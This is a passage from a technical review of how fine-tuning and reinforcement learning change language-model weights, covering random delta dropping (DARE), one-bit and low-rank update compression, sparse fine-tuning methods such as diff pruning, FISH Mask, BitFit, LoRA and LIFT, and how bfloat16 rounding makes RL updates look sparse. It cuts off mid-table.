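In most of their tests, a random selection also did better than keeping the entries that had changed most. This doesn't show that large changes are unimportant, because the large entries weren't rescaled. When Yu and colleagues rescaled them, the results were even worse. At a drop rate of 70%, the GSM8K score of a 7B model fell from 46.7 to 0.4. The likely reason is that the rescaling factor is too large for such a selection. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 30% make up about 58% of the total size, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the update almost twice as strong.

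### Large updates

DARE fails when the weight update is large. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from a Code Llama model, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues dropped only 10% of the update relative to Llama 2, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 63.4 to zero. They conclude that DARE works when most changes are within about 0.002.

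Deng and colleagues found the same problem in a math model whose weights had changed by an average of 0.017, more than 20 times as much as a similar model's. The model scored 64.5 on GSM8K with the full update and zero after DARE dropped 30% of the update's entries at random. Keeping the largest 70% of the entries instead gave a score of 61.0.

The variance formula alone doesn't explain this, since making every entry of the update ten times as large scales its signal and noise equally. But a neuron also receives a signal from the pretrained weights, and that signal doesn't grow with the update. A large update can therefore add enough noise to drown it out.

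Yu and colleagues also tried dropping the fine-tuned weights instead of the changes to them. Dropping 10% of the weights cut WizardMath-13B's GSM8K score from 64.2 to 0.4. Setting a weight to zero removes its pretrained value as well as the change, so the collapse shows that the model depends on its pretrained weights. Yu and colleagues take it as confirmation that fine-tuning unlocks abilities the pretrained model already had and does not introduce new ones, but the experiment doesn't rule out new ones.

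### Better rescaling and less uniform dropping

At very high drop rates, the rescaling that preserves the update's average also makes the noise large. Deng and colleagues reduced the noise by dividing the surviving entries by a number *q* larger than 1 − *p*, which also makes the update weaker on average. For BERT with 99% of the update dropped, the best *q* on SST-2, the film-review task, was about 0.033. This meant multiplying the surviving entries by about 30 instead of 100, so the average strength of the update was about 30% of the original.

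A short calculation shows why a weaker update can be better. The expected squared error in a neuron's input is smallest when

average strength = 1 / (1 + (noise / signal)²)

where the noise is the amount under ordinary DARE. If the noise is 10% of the signal, the best strength is 99%, so ordinary rescaling is almost ideal. A best strength of 30% would correspond to noise about 1.5 times as large as the signal.

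The table gives GSM8K scores for four math models. Deng and colleagues chose the tuned factor with labeled validation examples.

| Model | Full update | DARE, 95% dropped | Tuned factor, 95% dropped | Largest 5% kept | DARE, 99% dropped | Tuned factor, 99% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
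| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

The factor can also be chosen without labels. When Deng and colleagues picked the one that least changed the output of the model's final layer on one batch of unlabeled text, MetaMath-7B scored 32.6 with 99% of its update dropped. The factor is a single number and could hardly teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must come from the random 1% of changes working with the pretrained weights.

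They also added a penalty during fine-tuning on the distance between the weights and their pretrained values. An L2 penalty grows with the square of each change, so it favors many small changes over a few large ones. An L1 penalty, which Panigrahi and colleagues also used, tends to leave many weights unchanged. On SST-2, a RoBERTa model trained with the L2 penalty scored 92.0 after ordinary DARE dropped 99% of its update, compared with 51.8 for a model trained without the penalty. With the L1 penalty, keeping only the largest 1% of the changes gave 91.9, compared with 68.0 without the penalty. How a model is trained can therefore affect whether a random 1% of the changes or the largest 1% is enough to preserve the skill.

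DELLA (Deep and colleagues, 2024, *DELLA-Merging*) drops small changes with a higher probability than large ones. Dividing each remaining change by its probability of being kept still preserves the average output, and the largest contributions add less noise. In tests that combined models for general language, math and code, DELLA scored 1.2 points higher than DARE on average. Developers use both methods to combine models, and the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its own versions of them.

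### One-bit updates and newer compression methods

Another way to shrink a weight update is to keep every entry but store it less precisely. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) kept only the sign of each change and one number per matrix for the size of all its changes. They set this number to the average size of the changes, then adjusted it so the model's outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model on 800 short passages of ordinary web text. The compressed update takes less than a tenth of the original space.

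On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, Llama 2 7B scored 39.0 before fine-tuning, 45.3 after it and 45.0 with the one-bit update. On GSM8K the scores were 13.6, 22.7 and 20.2. The signs and a few hundred scales kept about 95% of the gain on the first test and 73% on the second. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that changing the scales slightly can make a model much worse, and that storing more bits per entry improves the results.

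BitDelta and DARE exploit different kinds of redundancy. BitDelta discards the relative sizes of the changes within a matrix and keeps all their signs, while DARE discards most of the changes entirely. Neither result means that a few directions can capture the update. When Liu and colleagues approximated each matrix's update with 16 directions, the GSM8K score fell to 5.1, well below the pretrained model's.

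More heavily trained models are harder to compress. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million math examples. With more examples, the average size of a weight change rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and older compression methods did worse. Their method, also called D-QRELO, stores the signs of the changes as BitDelta does, then approximates the remaining error with a limited number of directions. It needs no training or data.

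They compared the methods on five models that developers had trained on large datasets.

| Method | Size of compressed update | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | 1/8 | 86% |
| Largest changes kept | 1/8 | 53% |
| BitDelta | 1/16 | 56% |
| Delta-CoMe | 1/8 | 14% |
| D-QRELO | 1/8 | 6% |

Delta-CoMe (2024) splits each matrix's update into directions and stores the more important ones with more bits. D-QRELO has the best published results on these heavily trained models. *Skill Weaving* (2026) uses it as a baseline alongside BitDelta and Delta-CoMe. BitDelta's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because its updates are half the size.

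The figure for random dropping may not apply to DARE. Most of the scores for random dropping are close to those of the pretrained models, as one would expect if the weight changes that were kept were not rescaled, whereas DARE usually scores zero when it fails on math models. Still, Li and colleagues' results suggest that the redundancy found in the fine-tuned models of 2023 is a poor guide to current ones. The evidence also comes from supervised fine-tuning, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparsity Curse* that DARE was designed for such updates.

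### What redundancy means for locating a skill

If a random tenth of an update is enough, the weights in it are not special. One could split the update at random into ten non-overlapping parts and expect each to work once its changes were multiplied by ten, so no single part would be necessary. Two independent random tenths share only about 1% of the model's weights and have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but they have nearly the same effect on the model.

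The surviving weights are a sample of the update, not the place where the skill is stored. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election even though those voters alone don't decide it.

Strictly, these subsets are not sufficient regions in the sense used for grafting, because rescaling moves their weights well beyond the fine-tuned values. The random controls in grafting experiments are not rescaled, so a random 1% region applies the update at only a hundredth of its average strength. Panigrahi and colleagues found that such a region left RoBERTa at chance on QNLI. Deng and colleagues also kept a random 1% of the update, in another RoBERTa model, but tuned the rescaling for each layer. Their model scored 90.4 on SST-2, compared with 92.1 for the full update. The standard deviation over four runs was 1.4 points, so the result did not depend on a lucky selection of weights.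 The tasks and training differ, but the missing rescaling may explain part of the failure of random grafts at 1%.

Rescaling can't make random selection work when only 0.01% of the update is kept. Each neuron in RoBERTa's feed-forward blocks takes 768 inputs from the block before it. Keeping a random tenth of the update leaves each neuron with about 77 changed weights, and keeping a random hundredth leaves about eight. At one weight in 10,000, only about one neuron in 13 has any changed weights. Learned masks of this size still recover most of the fine-tuned score, so the choice of weights matters at this size. He and colleagues likewise found that learned regions outperformed random ones most when the regions were small.

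These findings are compatible, because a weight update can contain a few very effective changes as well as many weaker ones that together have the same effect. But DARE's success is evidence against a skill being confined to a tiny region. If the skill depended entirely on 8,500 weights, dropping 90% of the update would leave changes to only about 850 of them, each ten times its original size.

The two kinds of result may also differ because the optimizers produced different kinds of update. Panigrahi and colleagues found their smallest regions after training with SGD, whereas Deng and colleagues trained their unpenalized models with AdamW. AdamW's weight changes contribute more evenly, which should help random dropping. Applying both DARE and a learned mask to each of two models, one trained with SGD and one with AdamW, would test this.

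## Training only a chosen few weights

Random dropping thins a weight update after training has finished. Sparse fine-tuning keeps the update sparse from the start by choosing some of the pretrained weights and training only those. In plain gradient descent, each step becomes

new weights = old weights − learning rate × mask × slope

Sparse fine-tuning trains only the weights inside a mask and keeps the rest frozen at their pretrained values. Panigrahi and colleagues did something similar when they retrained a grafted region. Developers use sparse fine-tuning mainly to save space, since they can store one pretrained model and a short list of changes for each task. The methods differ mostly in how they choose the mask. Four of the best-known rules for choosing it date from 2020 and 2021, and researchers first tested them on BERT and similar models.

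### A penalty on the number of changes

Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, let training choose which weights to change but charged a fixed price for each one. Their method minimizes

task loss + λ × number of changed weights

With λ set to 0.000000125, changing a million weights adds 0.125 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than that. An L1 penalty increases with the size of each change, whereas this penalty depends only on whether a weight changes.

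Like the grafting search, the method replaces zeros and ones with values that gradient descent can adjust. Guo and colleagues write the change to each weight as gate × size, where the gate lies between 0 and 1. During training, the gate depends on a learned score and a random draw. With their settings, the probability that a gate is nonzero is the sigmoid of its score. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of changed weights, and it varies smoothly with the scores.

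Every score starts at 5, which gives each gate a 99.3% chance of being open. Nearly all the weights can change at first, and the penalty gradually closes most of the gates. Training continues to adjust the sizes as this happens, so the remaining weights can compensate for those whose gates close. A grafting search can't make this adjustment because it must use the values already set by fine-tuning.

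After about three passes through the data, Guo and colleagues keep the largest 0.5% of the changes, fix the mask and train the surviving weights for three to five more passes. Omitting this extra training lowered the average validation score from 84.9 to 81.4 in a version without the exact 0.5% limit. They also tried a structured version that adds one shared gate for each matrix or bias vector. It left 28% of these matrices and vectors completely unchanged, compared with 6% for the plain version, and scored better.

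A fully fine-tuned copy of BERT-large takes up 1,297 megabytes, while an update to 0.5% of its weights takes up 13.6, including the positions of the changed weights. However, each training step takes 1.5 to 2 times as long and needs more memory.

### Fisher information, trial runs and biases

A cheaper approach is to choose the mask before training and never revise it. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, rank the weights by an estimate of their Fisher information:

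importance = average over examples of (slope of the log probability of the correct label)²

Squaring stops opposite slopes from canceling. If a weight has a slope of 0.3 on one example and −0.3 on another, its average slope is zero, but its importance, the average squared slope, is 0.09. The FISH Mask contains the weights with the highest importance. In the FISH Mask experiments, 32 labeled examples were enough to choose a good mask. Optimizers such as AdamW already keep a running average of squared slopes, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that this average selects weights about as well as the Fisher estimate does.

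Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, choose the weights with a trial run. They fine-tune the whole model, mark the weights with the largest values of

|trial value − pretrained value|

and then return every weight to its pretrained value and train only the marked ones. They wanted to apply a skill learned from English examples to languages with little labeled data. To do this, they trained one sparse update on plain text in the new language and another on the English task, then added both to the pretrained model. The language updates changed 4.3% of the weights in a multilingual version of BERT, and the best task updates changed 8%.

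Averaged over the target languages, the combined model labeled 71.1% of words with the right part of speech. Training the same number of random weights gave 69.2%, so choosing the weights helped only a little. It helped more on parsing sentences, where the scores were 37.8 and 33.9. Ansell and colleagues also found that the distance a weight moves can be a misleading basis for selecting it. When they trained on plain text, most of the weights that moved furthest belonged to the embedding matrix, and selecting those weights damaged the results. They solved this by separating the input and output embeddings and freezing the output copy.

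Later methods also start with a trial run. *DeFTX* (2025) builds on this approach for transfer between languages, and Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, use a similar method on large language models. Panda et al. report that their method outperformed full fine-tuning and LoRA on instruction following, reasoning, math and summarization, and that the models retained their skills better when later trained on other tasks.

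BitFit, which Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg proposed in 2021, uses the simplest rule, setting the mask to one for every bias and zero for everything else. It needs no trial run or data to choose the weights. In BERT-large, it trains about 260,000 weights, or about 0.08% of the total. It can't work on models that have no biases, such as Google's T5.

The table compares these rules on BERT-large by average GLUE score. The two papers average the tasks differently, so each score should be compared with the full fine-tuning score from the same paper.

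| Weights trained | Share trained | Average score | Full fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by diff pruning, structured | 0.5% | 80.6 | 80.6 | Guo and colleagues |
| Most moved in ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5% | 75.5 | 80.6 | Guo and colleagues |
| Chosen by diff pruning | 0.5% | 81.5 | 82.5 | Sung and colleagues |
| Highest Fisher information | 0.5% | 82.6 | 82.5 | Sung and colleagues |
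| Highest Fisher information | 0.08% | 81.3 | 82.5 | Sung and colleagues |
| Biases | 0.08% | 81.2 | 82.5 | Sung and colleagues |
| Random | 0.5% | 76.8 | 82.5 | Sung and colleagues |

The random mask's results vary widely between tasks. On SST-2, the film-review task, it scored 93.4, only 1.5 points below full fine-tuning. About four fifths of its shortfall against the FISH Mask comes from three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (43.2 against 61.6), MRPC paraphrases and RTE. Apparently, training almost any 1.6 million weights is enough for an easy task, but the choice of weights matters more when a task is harder or has few examples. The choice may matter less in reinforcement learning, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that random sparse subsets are enough there.

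### Where a skill can go and where it usually goes

These results show that a small subset of weights can hold a skill when only those weights are trained. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning stores the skill in that subset, because freezing 99.5% of the weights prevents the skill from spreading to them.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large in the ordinary way, kept only the largest 0.5% of the weight changes, and trained those weights further. The average score was still 5.1 points below full fine-tuning, while structured diff pruning matched full fine-tuning with the same number of weights. So 0.5% of the weights could hold the skills, but the weights that changed most in ordinary fine-tuning were a poor choice. This doesn't prove that ordinary fine-tuning had spread the skills out, because a learned mask might have found a better set of weights in the same update.

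Weights chosen by Fisher information show a similar contrast between grafting and training. Grafting the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information left RoBERTa well short of its fine-tuned score on QNLI. When Sung and colleagues trained only the top 0.08% in BERT-large, the model scored 93.3 on QNLI, compared with 93.4 for full fine-tuning. The two experiments used different models, amounts of data and Fisher estimates, but biases showed the same pattern.

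Most of the model's ability still comes from the frozen weights. Sung and colleagues also trained an image classifier from random weights while updating only a fixed 0.5% of them. It reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. Choosing a new 0.5% after every pass through the data raised accuracy to 90.5%, but allowed many more than 0.5% of the weights to change over the whole run.

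### LoRA: few directions instead of few weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a more common way to make fine-tuning cheaper, and people often describe it in similar terms, as training less than 1% of the parameters. But it limits the rank of the weight update, not the number of weights that change. For each matrix it trains two thin matrices, *B* with *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows, and computes

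weight update = scale × *B* × *A*

Suppose *r* is 1, *B* is the column (1, 2) and *A* is the row (3, 4). With a scale of 1, the update has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). All four entries change, but the second row has to be twice the first. A sparse update could instead change only the top left and bottom right entries, by any amounts.

In a real model, the difference is much greater. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) applied LoRA with a rank of 8 to the 2,048 × 2,048 attention matrices of OLMo-1B, an open language model with 1.28 billion weights. LoRA trains about 33,000 numbers per matrix, and these change all 4.2 million entries. Across the whole model, the count of trained numbers is 0.16% of the count of weights, but LoRA changes about 21% of the weights. A sparse update to only the diagonal of one of these matrices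 would change 0.05% of its entries and could still have the full rank of 2,048.

The small number of parameters trained in LoRA is therefore not evidence that the skill sits in a few weights. Subramanian and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which a model learned math reasoning through a LoRA variant that trained just 13 numbers, each of which affected whole matrices. They also tested whether an ordinary LoRA update depended on particular weights. Freezing the parts of LoRA responsible for its 1,000 largest changes barely changed OLMo-1B's accuracy, which was 62.8% with freezing and 62.7% without.

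One can also make LoRA's matrices sparse. Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters*, found sparse versions that performed as well as the full ones. How many parameters they trained in each layer mattered more than exactly which ones.

### Principal weights

LIFT, short for low-rank informed sparse fine-tuning, uses rank to decide which weights to train but doesn't limit the rank of the update. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, first replace each pretrained matrix with its best approximation of rank *r*, which keeps the strongest patterns across rows and columns and discards the rest. They then mark the positions where the approximation has its largest entries:

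mask = 1 where |entry of the rank-*r* approximation| is among the *k* largest, and 0 elsewhere

They call the marked weights principal weights. Training updates these weights in the original matrix, and the approximation is used only to choose their positions. A small example matrix shows how this selection differs from picking the largest weights.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
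| Row 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

LIFT would train the four 2s, even though the 3 is larger, because the best rank-1 approximation keeps the block of 2s and sets the 3 to zero. The block as a whole is the stronger pattern, as measured by its singular value of 4.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this rule did much better than choosing weights by size, by gradient, by movement or at random. LIFT usually trains about 5% of the weights. After training on 10,000 math examples, Llama 3 8B averaged 81.8 on seven arithmetic tests with LIFT, 80.2 with full fine-tuning and 79.4 with LoRA. On eight commonsense tests, the scores were 87.9, 86.6 and 83.5, respectively.

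Liu and colleagues tried several sizes for LIFT and LoRA and reported the best results, which makes both methods look slightly better than they are. The best size also varied by task, with the top commonsense score coming from training a quarter as many weights as the top arithmetic score did. With the larger number, the commonsense score fell to 84.2, below full fine-tuning.

LIFT is the most relevant of these methods to current language models, but it does little to locate a particular skill. Its first mask depends only on the pretrained weights, so it is the same for arithmetic, commonsense and any other task. Liu and colleagues then recompute the mask during training, since the approximation changes as the weights do. More than 5% of the weights can therefore change over the whole run, although most are still unchanged at the end. The final updates are nearly full rank, unlike LoRA's,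 and change individual weights more than full fine-tuning does.

Adding small random noise to the principal weights of Llama 2 7B reduced its arithmetic accuracy to zero, while the same noise on weights chosen by other rules had little effect. This might suggest that the best weights to train are the ones a model depends on most.

### Training the most critical weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested that idea on super weights, which are single weights whose removal ruins a model. Setting two of them to zero in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 13 to about 48,000. They then trained selected weights on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, and froze the rest.

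| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Numbers trained | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weights and their neighbors | about 37,000 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the same kind of matrix | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the same kind of matrix | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so training the super weights destroyed an ability the model already had. Training the same number of random weights in the feed-forward down matrices improved that ability slightly. Training the super weights failed in the same way in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo.

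Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as a plausible explanation, though they haven't proved it. A super weight has an outsized effect on the output, so the loss has a steep slope with respect to it. Training therefore makes large changes to the super weight, and the frozen weights around it can't compensate. Direct training changed the super weights by 8% of their value on average, and some by as much as 31%.

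The experiment is a good warning against assuming that important weights are useful to train, but it has weaknesses. The random result comes from a single run on the smaller model. The paper also gives two accounts of how it chose the 4,096 super weights, by size in one place and by the activation spikes they cause in another. Only 58 positions caused the largest spikes across 1,000 passages of text, so most of the 4,096 are probably just large weights. In five other models, setting the two largest weights to zero did no harm. A few critical weights among the 4,096 could have caused the whole collapse.

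All the runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, and the trained models ended up worse than the untrained one. A lower rate might have prevented the damage, but the super weights might then have learned a little or nothing. The result therefore shows that training super weights in the usual way risks damaging the model, but not how much they could learn.

LIFT also trains weights that the model is sensitive to, and it succeeds. One difference is the number of weights it trains. In a 7-billion-weight model, LIFT trains hundreds of millions of weights together, so a change in one can offset the effect of a change in another.

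### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Freezing most weights should also help a model keep its earlier abilities. After math training, Llama 3.2 3B did more than 5% better on commonsense questions with LIFT than with full fine-tuning, and more than 12% better than with LoRA. Lin and colleagues introduced sparse memory fine-tuning in 2025 mainly to preserve earlier abilities.

The method adds memory layers to the model instead of choosing among its existing weights. Each layer holds a table of vectors, and for each token the model reads only the few rows that best match it. Changing a row therefore affects only the inputs that use that row, whereas changing a weight in ordinary fine-tuning can affect every input.

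Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added three such layers, with 16,384 rows each, to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights. They first trained the new layers on general assistant responses. Then they trained on medical exam questions, and at each step updated only the 512 rows per layer with the highest scores:

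score = share of reads in this batch × log(share of reads in this batch / usual share of reads)

A row that normally gets 0.5% of reads but 2% in a medical batch scores about 0.028. A row that gets the same share in both cases, such as 2%, scores zero however heavily the batch uses it, because changing it would also affect ordinary text.

| Model | Medical questions | General trivia | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
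|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory fine-tuning forgot almost nothing, but it learned only about half as much as the other methods. LoRA might have forgotten less if Gupta and colleagues had stopped training it at the same 2.5-point gain, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from updating few rows. The choice of rows mattered. An older scoring rule, which counts how many ordinary batches read a row instead of how often they read it, raised the medical score by only 0.2 points in the same design.

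## Reinforcement learning and the small share of weights it changes

Sparse fine-tuning keeps a weight update small by freezing most of the model. Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged even when none are frozen. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten published models with the versions their developers started from, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were the same after reinforcement learning. In the supervised fine-tuning runs they checked, only 6% to 15% were the same.

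Later measurements suggest that reinforcement learning changes nearly every weight, but that most of the changes are too small to show in the number format that stores the model. So training may not pick out a small region by itself, and a mask may still be needed to find one.

### Counts from published models

The table gives six of the ten models.

| Model | Training method | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|
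| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% |

GRPO samples several answers to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. DPO and KTO learn from a fixed collection of answers that people or models have already judged. Six of the ten models were trained on such collections, so the finding is not limited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

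Most weights can stay unchanged even after long training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for more than 8,000 steps, starting directly from a pretrained model. In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell early in training and then leveled off near 80%.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model with the same data and settings, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. Those weights were enough to learn the skill. With DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for full training. With PRIME, the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 72.2, compared with 69.8 for full training.

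They also report that the two versions are nearly identical. With a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of those matches are automatic, because the weights outside the region hardly moved in the first run and could not move in the second. If these runs left as many weights unchanged as the published DPO and PRIME models did, about two thirds of the changed weights matched for DPO and three fifths for PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many of the starting model's weights would also have matched at that tolerance.

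### Training on text the model already finds likely

The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on text it was already likely to produce, so the weights need little adjustment. To test this, they looked for cases of supervised training on text the model was likely to produce and preference training on text it was unlikely to produce.

| Training | Text | Share unchanged |
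|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | Likely | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated in rounds | Likely | 69.4% |
| Supervised, on outside examples | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar data | Likely | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that preparation | Unfamiliar | 7.7% |

The type of text is a better predictor of how many weights change than the type of training is. Many reinforcement learning methods penalize drifting away from the starting model, but this penalty made little difference in two GRPO runs. The run with the penalty left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, and the one without it left 68.8%.

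Several of these figures come from published models whose developers used different data and settings, so the type of text isn't the only difference between the rows. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a stronger model grades every token. When both methods started from the same 8-billion-weight model, distillation left 51.6% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 77.2%. The supervised training that produced the starting model left 8.1% unchanged. Training on the model's own text may account for much of the difference from supervised fine-tuning, but the kind of feedback evidently matters too.

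The reasoning also has a gap, because text that the model assigns high probability produces small gradients, which lead to small steps with plain gradient descent but not with AdamW. The weights could still stay near their starting values if the gradients kept changing sign, since the steps would then largely cancel. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

### How rounding hides small changes

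Zhu and colleagues call the sparsity "a surface artifact". Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, so a weight appears unchanged if it moves by less than about half the gap to the next value the format can represent.

The table shows how many AdamW steps a weight would need before its stored value changes, assuming each step is about as large as the learning rate and all go in the same direction.

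| Size of the weight | Movement needed | Steps at a learning rate of 0.000003 | Steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 82 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.0020 | 652 | 20 |

If the steps went up and down at random, the distance covered would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. The weight near 0.02 would then typically need about 400 steps at the lower rate instead of 21.

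Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used the lower rate in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* shows that in a GRPO run on a 30-billion-weight model, the share of weights that changed in one step depended almost entirely on the number format used for the comparison.

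| Format | Share changed in one step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer spacing than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded from saved versions of the PRIME model that 72% of its weights were never updated during training. The bfloat16 format of those saved versions weakens this conclusion, because rounding could make a weight look unchanged even if it had been updated at every step.

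If rounding causes the sparsity, larger steps should make it disappear. Zhu and colleagues report that it largely did when they raised the learning rate, though they give no figure. Both their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly vanished when the weights were in 32-bit format. In practice, developers can't raise the learning rate very far. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005, so at the rates where reinforcement learning works, bfloat16 still hides most of each step.

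Rounding doesn't fully explain why so few weights change. Small updates add up in the 32-bit copy of the weights, so updates that keep going in one direction eventually change the stored value too. If a small weight still has its old value after thousands of steps, its updates must have been weak or have largely canceled. Supervised fine-tuning also generally uses higher learning rates, which could partly explain why it changes many more weights. Training the same model with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, and comparing the 32-bit weights would show how much of the difference remains.

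### How to count an unchanged weight

The number of weights counted as changed also depends on how they are compared. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring bfloat16 values are closer together than Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance of 0.00001, so their method misses some real changes. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. This change spans more than a hundred representable values but is smaller than the tolerance, so the weight is counted as unchanged.

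They use a relative threshold instead, counting a weight as unchanged if it differs by no more than a thousandth of its size. Neighboring bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so the test is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical.

The method for deciding which weights count as unchanged greatly affects the result for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained on math problems with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues count 53.8% of its weights as unchanged, while Wu and colleagues, in *Sparsity Curse*, report 77.4% with a fixed threshold. The share that changed is therefore 46% or 23%, depending on the method. Mukherjee and colleagues report similar shifts for some models in their appendix when they tighten the tolerance to 0.00000001.

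| Model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B (DPO) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning under the stricter test. Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, come from two versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model that had an unusually long training run on mixed tasks.

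It is also consistent for 99% of weights to stay unchanged in a single step but only 54% over a whole run, since different weights cross a rounding boundary at different steps. Many weights do change more than once, however. In *SparseRL-Sync*, by the tenth step, about 72% of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had changed in an earlier step.

### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain where the visible changes fall with three successive filters, which they call gates.

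The first limits the size of each step. The model learns from its own recent answers, and the algorithm restricts how far the probabilities of those answers can shift at once. The size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If one step changes the model's outputs by a divergence of at most *K*, then for small steps

size of the weight change ≤ √(2*K* / μ)

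where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to any direction in which the weights move. This holds even without an explicit penalty on drift, which would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that removing the penalty made little difference. But a large network has many directions that barely affect its outputs. If the weights move in those directions, μ is close to zero and the bound permits very large changes.

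The second gate is the structure of the pretrained matrices. Zhu and colleagues argue that a limited step tends to avoid a matrix's strongest directions, because changing those would alter the outputs too much. Shen and colleagues measured how far training turned the strongest directions in one representative layer. Supervised fine-tuning turned some by more than 10 degrees, on-policy distillation by about 1 degree, and reinforcement learning by less than half a degree.

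The third gate is the rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the update look sparse.

The second and third gates are hard to tell apart by counting changed weights. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes fewer of the principal weights, which LIFT selects for supervised fine-tuning, than expected by chance. Rounding alone would produce some of this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need larger movements before their stored values change. In Shen and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, 73% of the visible changes were among the smallest 30% of the weights.

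Zhu and colleagues also trained selected weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model and froze the rest. The scores below are averages over four sets of competition math problems.

| Weights trained | Share trained | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
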